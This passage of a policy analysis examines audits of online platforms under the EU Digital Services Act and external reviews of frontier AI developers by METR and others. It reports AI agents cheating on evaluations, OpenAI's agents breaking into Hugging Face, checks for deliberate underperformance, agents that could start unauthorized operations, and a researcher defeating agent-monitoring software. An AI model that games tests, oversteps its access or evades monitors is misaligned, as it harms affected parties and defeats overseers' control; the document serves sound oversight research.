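The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. According to Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, the accounting firm EY audited Facebook by copying the text of the law as its criteria and adding Facebook's own definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours, and "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year. EY's contract excluded opinions on legal interpretation, and Holznagel found no case in which EY told Facebook that a definition was inadequate.

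EY was therefore checking Facebook partly against Facebook's own reading of the law, much as auditors in Illinois will check developers against the developers' own frameworks. The audit did at least make the definitions public, so others could criticize them.

Auditors were just as cautious about risk assessments. Platforms must do a new assessment before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risk. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when a new assessment is needed, but none of the three said that a particular launch should have had one. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which are the part of a platform most like an AI model.

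The audits had the largest gaps in areas that the European Commission was already investigating. An industry group of audit firms had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence that the auditor had not seen. So auditors gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok managed major risks. Albert suspects that they also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

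X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave opinions despite the Commission's investigation, and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on risk management. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those duties, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. X then hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. By KPMG's count, X received no negative opinion on any single duty in the second round, although BDO's overall verdict was negative because of the number of investigations. Part of the apparent improvement between the two rounds therefore came from X's change of auditor.

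Auditors can be firmer when they have a benchmark. In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on protecting children online. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines. Snapchat, for example, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its whole site, arguing that this would drive users to less safe alternatives. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected that argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, but Pornhub had not changed its policy.

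### What changed, and what led to fines

KPMG's comparison found that several platforms stopped showing advertisements to minors altogether, and most set up formal processes for assessing risk. Others added contact points and languages, often halfway through the audit year. KPMG found little evidence yet that the content moderation fixes would last.

Nobody can say how much of this the audits caused. Every very large platform must be audited, so there is no comparison group like California's uninspected firms. The Commission was also pressing the platforms directly. KPMG counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations.

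By July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*). It fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. None of these cases appears to have started with an audit finding.

The European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and sent the company its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before anyone published a DSA audit. The *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) quotes FTI's audit, which found X's advertisement archive too difficult for an average user to search, but the Commission had already reached that view through its own tests. In those tests, X made users wait 200 seconds for a report that its system could deliver in 15. According to Fabbri's *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026), the Commission also relied on X's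 answers to its questions, independent studies and interviews with experts.

Temu had not published an audit by December 2025. The European Commission fined it €200 million for a poor risk assessment, after test purchases turned up chargers that failed basic safety checks and toys with parts that could suffocate a baby (Mondaq, *European Commission Fines Temu €200 Million For Breaching The Digital Services Act*, 2026). In October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to measure risks on its own site with "reliable metrics" (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026).

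The Commission's testers found that AliExpress recommended and advertised many illegal products before removing them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* (2026). AliExpress's first auditor had given no conclusion on the duties the company turned out to have breached.

These cases support ARI's proposal to keep government examiners working alongside private auditors. If the Commission had waited for auditors to find the problems, it might have had no case against Temu or AliExpress.

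The DSA now covers an AI developer too. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI will need yearly audits of how ChatGPT handles risks such as illegal content and harm to users' mental health.

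### How large does a fine have to be?

A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of obeying a rule with the expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, can save $2 million by cutting short a test that its framework promises, and thinks the Illinois Attorney General has a one-in-five chance of finding out. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $200,000, and Alder can expect to gain at least $1.8 million by breaking its promise.

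Fines would have to reach $10 million to remove that gain. Better detection alone would not be enough, because even if Alder were certain to be caught, it would pay a $1 million fine to save $2 million.

A developer at Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the state's maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. The table compares maximum penalties for that company and for one with $20 billion in revenue. The electricity grid row uses the $1 million daily limit that applied when grid standards became binding.

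| Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, first violation: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Illinois, later violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| Grid, one violation lasting 30 days: $30 million | 6% | 0.15% |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Slightly over 3% | 3% |
| EU Digital Services Act: 6% of turnover | 6% | 6% |

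Only the European fines rise as a company grows. But a high maximum has little effect if officials rarely impose it, and most of the grid's early penalty notices carried no fine. Detection matters just as much. New York City can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation of its hiring law. If its officials catch about 6% of breaches, as the comptroller's figures suggest, the expected fine is at most $30. Each day can count as a new violation, but the city can only impose these fines if it detects the breach.

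Illinois's fines should work better for breaches that are easy to see. If Alder skips its audit, no summary will appear and the state will probably notice. A shortened test is much harder to notice from outside, and auditors would need good access to catch it. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost less than the maximum fine, while a more thorough one would cost at least as much, so Alder has a reason to buy the cheaper kind.

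The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost customers, managers' own wish to obey the law, and what a company gains from being safer. Levine's figures imply that an inspected firm in California saved about $6,600 a year on insurance because its injury costs were lower. A developer gains less from preventing a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, so more of its incentive has to come from fines.

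### Do harsh penalties make companies hide problems?

Larger fines could also make companies less honest. A developer that might owe $10 million for a mistake has a reason not to look for mistakes, or not to write them down. X similarly objected that the Commission would create bad incentives by using X's own risk assessment as evidence against it. The Commission replied that platforms would treat risk assessments as a formality if regulators had to ignore them. That is a good answer in X's case, because X had identified risks with its "verified" badges and done too little about them, but it is less reassuring for a company that finds a problem and is still working out how to fix it.

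The effect of a penalty seems to depend on what it punishes. In the late 1980s, the federal workplace safety agency imposed multimillion-dollar fines on a few large plants for keeping poor injury records. Levine notes that the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. The fines probably led plants to report injuries they had been leaving out, since the plants are unlikely to have become twice as dangerous.

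Leniency can also encourage companies to report their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for companies that did so. Facilities were more likely to report violations if they had recently faced enforcement, and if state law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. The study was not an experiment, but it suggests that companies are most likely to report violations when they fear being caught and expect better treatment for reporting.

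Illinois's caps on fines could make it cheaper for a company to hide a violation than to report it. Suppose Alder discovers that it has broken its framework. If it tells the Attorney General, it could be fined $1 million. If it instead announces that it kept every promise, it commits a second violation, and its fines could total $4 million. But if the chance of getting caught is one in five, the expected fine for lying is only $800,000.

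The Attorney General could change that without a new law, because the caps only set maximum penalties. If Alder could expect to pay half as much when it reported its own breach, reporting would cost it $500,000, while lying would still cost $800,000. The discount should end once an auditor has asked about the problem, because otherwise Alder could wait to confess until somebody was about to find out.

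## Can auditors see and measure enough inside an AI developer?

Fines and honest auditors do little if nobody can find the breach. The colleges that re-checked audits in Gujarat could measure smoke from the same chimney, but an AI auditor has to find out what a company trained, how it tested the result and whether its safeguards work, mostly from material the company controls. METR, which now has staff working inside Anthropic, has reviewed frontier developers several times before, and its accounts are useful evidence of how much an outsider can learn.

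### What METR's reviews found

METR takes no payment for this work, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although developers have given it access to their models and credits for using them. The terms of its reviews have varied a great deal:

| Subject | Time | What reviewers could use | Control over the published text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | About ten weeks | Unredacted drafts, written answers, one formal staff interview | Anthropic checked it for secrets and changed nothing |
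| Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report | About three weeks | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Anthropic could veto publication |
| AI agents inside four developers, 2026 | February to March | Internal models, non-public information | Companies approved the non-public evidence |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, 2026 | Three weeks | Code, documents, some technical staff | Public summary only, which OpenAI could redact |
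| OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, 2026 | A few days on site | Records of one week of the incident | OpenAI set the terms of the investigation |
| Speed of Anthropic's research, 2026 | 11 weeks | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

In its 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to act on their own in harmful ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how its reviewers tested that argument claim by claim. They sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that had to be true for the evidence to be meaningful. They then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but were able to interview only one.

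The most useful discovery came from the checklist: training might have put more than negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic had first answered that the pressure was negligible, so the reasoning should have been a fair guide to what the model was doing. It found the possible problem when METR asked for details, and it revised parts of its report. METR ended with three significant objections, down from six in an earlier draft, and agreed that the risk was very low.

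An outsider's question had led to the correction, but Anthropic found the error itself. If the company had repeated its first answer, METR might not have been able to tell it was wrong. The reviewers also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model.

The next review found a misleading survey result. Anthropic relied largely on a staff survey to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do a junior researcher's job. It reported that none of 16 employees thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for one within three months. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

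Private answers from Anthropic settled some of METR's objections but raised other doubts. Anthropic told the reviewers that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in the other experiments. Anthropic revised the report within three weeks of sharing it, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

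In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to support it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". A pass-or-fail audit report would have left out these problems, and readers would have trusted Anthropic's method more than METR did.

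In all three reviews, METR responded to a case the developer had written. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR built its own case, studying the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small unauthorized operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Each company got a private report and could approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

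A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents, and succeeded with modest effort. But METR judged that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would also have covered the models' planning.

METR and Redwood Research then each sent one person to OpenAI for a similar exercise in July and August, and they found several weaknesses in its monitoring. OpenAI told the two evaluators that it had fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would have to judge whether the company's plan for fixing the weaknesses was good enough, which METR and Redwood had no duty to do.

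Other groups have tested developers' models. Apollo Research examined an early version of Opus 4, and Anthropic let METR discuss the results with Apollo. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also tested Claude models. Such tests can provide evidence for an audit, but they don't examine how a developer makes decisions.

### Who controls the public version

Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access in the autumn of 2026, but the public report omits much of what METR learned because Anthropic removed it. METR was assessing whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up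 to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it. According to METR's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether its findings depended on that material. Many of its most important findings depended on the redacted material.

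Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This worry is reasonable, since a report on the danger of rapid progress should not speed up that progress. It justifies keeping the details from competitors, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a regulator.

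METR had weaker rights at OpenAI. After the monitoring exercise, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary. Readers who don't know that a passage is missing may think the summary is complete and fail to discount its conclusion.

A company can also limit a review by narrowing its scope. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, during an incident that lasted about two months. OpenAI let outside investigators examine only the week of that attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators wrote 91 pages about that week, while OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the whole incident in less depth. No independent investigator has published a comparable account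 of the other weeks.

### What each kind of access can support

An auditor who sees only a model's answers can show that the model can do a task. METR has tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen this way, without the companies' involvement. A failed test is much weaker evidence that a model can't do the task, because it might succeed with better tools or more attempts. The auditor also learns nothing about unreleased models or how the company trained its released ones.

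Suppose an auditor tests the public version of the model from Alder, the fictional developer whose cyber test ran with half the tools disconnected, and finds that the model can break into a network after all. That would show that Alder's result was wrong, but not why, so the auditor could not tell whether Alder's other tests had the same fault.

Access to the model's internals can help explain a result. Auditors might read the model's full written reasoning instead of a summary, test it with its filters switched off, or study the activity inside the network. METR had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. This helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and also revealed many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). At Alder, an auditor who read the full transcripts would probably notice the model calling tools that did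 not respond.

But auditors can trust a model's reasoning only if they know how the company trained it, and the company holds the training records. Anthropic's corrected answer in 2025 was important because METR's reviewers had seen the reasoning but needed information from the company to know how far to trust it. Even auditors who can see inside a model still need access to the company's documents and staff.

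Documents and interviews let an auditor check the company's account of itself. An auditor would also use them to learn that Alder's managers had fixed the launch date before the test began. But an interview shows what somebody believes, which may be wrong. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because they took little effort to give and partly because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

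Auditors also need staff to feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell auditors. Written rules on what staff may disclose would help, as would a ban on punishing them for answering auditors honestly.

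The most demanding form of access lets the auditor use the company's live systems, as METR did when it attacked the monitoring software. Only this kind of access can show directly that a control works, since a document can describe a control that was never put into operation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Without that data, investigators may be unable to determine what caused an incident, even if they can describe what went wrong.

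More access does not always change the answer much. Anthropic had publicly estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR, which also had data on unreleased models, estimated 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. But METR's understanding of whether anything would soon stop the acceleration changed several times as it received more detailed information. Reviewers who had stopped earlier might have reported a different conclusion in good faith.

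Brundage and colleagues based their assurance levels on such differences in access, and METR's experience supports having auditors state which level they reached. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR because it was too sensitive, which suggests that auditors should also tell readers what they requested and did not receive.

### The limits of measurement

Even an auditor who sees everything may not know what a result means, because there are no agreed pass marks for most of frontier AI's dangerous abilities. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but a regulator cannot tell from that phrase whether the risk is acceptable. METR also complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would have counted against its claim that the model had no dangerous goals. Without such criteria set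 in advance, an auditor can criticize a company's argument but has difficulty failing it.

Test results also depend on the testers' effort and equipment. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as making 1,000 attempts and choosing the answer by vote. Both could be right, because they described different ways of using the model. An auditor should therefore report the number of attempts, the tools and the cost along with the score.

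Even a single evaluator can struggle to produce comparable results. METR found five cases of cheating in its measurement of Opus 4.5 and 19 in its measurement of Opus 4.6. But it used different testing infrastructure and different ways of detecting cheating, so part of the increase may come from the change in methods. AI auditors need more standardized methods before a regulator can base a fine on a change in a score.

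Tests can also become too easy. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated: models scored so highly that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test may still show that a model has an ability, but it no longer helps to show that the model lacks a more dangerous one. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

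When tests can't rule out a danger, reviewers look for other reassurance. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if customers had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It relied partly on similar evidence in its May review. Using such evidence is sensible after a release, but an auditor deciding whether a model should be released doesn't have it. Relying on it also resembles NASA managers' reasoning before the shuttle accidents, although METR disclosed its reliance and asked Anthropic for stronger tests.

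Models and safeguards also change between reviews. METR's May review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had. At OpenAI, the reviewers assessed the monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was expanding the system during the review.

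### Continuous and AI-assisted auditing

One response to rapid change is to check continuously. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates why this could help. It disclosed a gap in one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests. The gap concerned chemical and biological weapons, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed it for eleven months. METR's reviews of the sabotage reports would not have found it, because those reports deliberately excluded the risk of people misusing a model.

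An automated check that sent each filter a few test requests every day might have found the gap much sooner. Such continuous auditing suits questions with a known right answer, such as whether a filter is on, who can open the weight files, or whether customers are using the version that the auditor examined. It is less suited to judging whether the filter is good enough. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its staff's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instead of 10%. An outside auditor could confirm the percentage of use being monitored every day, but would still need people to test whether the monitoring catches anything.

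Permanent access also increases the risk of leaks. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a proposal from Koen van der Veen of OpenMined for audits that don't require the developer to hand over its model. Such audits could make frequent checks more acceptable to both sides, but they would not replace interviews or attacks on live systems.

Auditors will also need AI to review the evidence. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, found that reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, but found it unreliable for this work, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They noticed no specific cases of it lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected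 any.

The more common problem was gullibility. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the investigators, told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining. A persuasive manager can mislead a human auditor in the same way, but a model that reads thousands of records may repeat one mistake in all of them, which makes spot checks by people essential. METR has recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important reviews and have people verify their judgements, so that the result does not depend on one model's blind spots.

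*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives a further reason for caution about models' judgement. It asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give about 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

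*TASTE* tests choices between research proposals, which is not auditing. It provides little evidence about tasks such as finding every release without a matching test report, where the model only has to search and somebody can check its answer against the files. It is more relevant to adequacy reviews, in which an auditor has to decide which of two safeguards is better or whether a safety argument has a serious flaw. Auditors should not leave those decisions to a model, and the November results give no sign that newer models will soon be good at them. The human figure of 77% also suggests that experts often disagree about such questions.

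Regulators could test AI audit tools with planted errors, as they could human auditors. The tests could also include records in which a model gives a convincing but false explanation for what it did, because GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have struggled with those. A tool that found 95% of missing documents but 30% of false explanations would be useful for checking whether records are complete, but it would be dangerous to rely on it to check a model's explanations.

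### The AI Safety Index on independent audits

Developers also differ in how far they have prepared for outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

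Independent review and outside testing before release count towards the index's grade for risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while the other four companies failed. The index praises OpenAI for working with a range of outside testers and Anthropic for committing to third-party audits. It recommends that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit and that Meta set up a way to audit its safety framework. It also finds that even the fuller frameworks companies had recently published sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits".

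The experts based these grades on public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered, not on an audit. They collected nothing after 3 June, so the index does not reflect the White House accord. A company could also improve its grade by publishing a promise it does not keep. The index is more useful for showing which companies have not made the promise at all.

A developer that commits to outside review may also leave some important documents without it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested an external review of the August risk report, which disclosed the eleven-month gap, but had not done so.

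### Who would do the work

The few groups with experience inside frontier developers are already stretched. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the scale and pace of AI development. They are struggling to build new tests fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly that evaluators need a viable way to pay for their work.

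Demand for auditors is about to grow, since the accord's six signatories are due to hire them by the end of December 2026. If each signatory were assessed twice a year in the way METR studied Anthropic's research speed, at 11 weeks per assessment, the work would take one team 132 weeks. Three teams would spend most of the year on that single question, with little time left to examine security, biological risks or company governance.

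Large accounting and consulting firms could supply auditors much faster than nonprofits can. Their staff know how to sample records, document evidence and conduct interviews, which make up much of an audit. Fewer people can recognize when a technical claim does not follow from the evidence, as METR did with the staff survey and the checklist answer. In a mixed team, accountants could check access lists and release records while a few specialists examine the tests. Regulators could also ask for fewer, deeper audits of the riskiest questions until more specialists are available. Otherwise, companies may meet their deadlines by hiring firms that can verify the paperwork but lack the expertise to judge the model.
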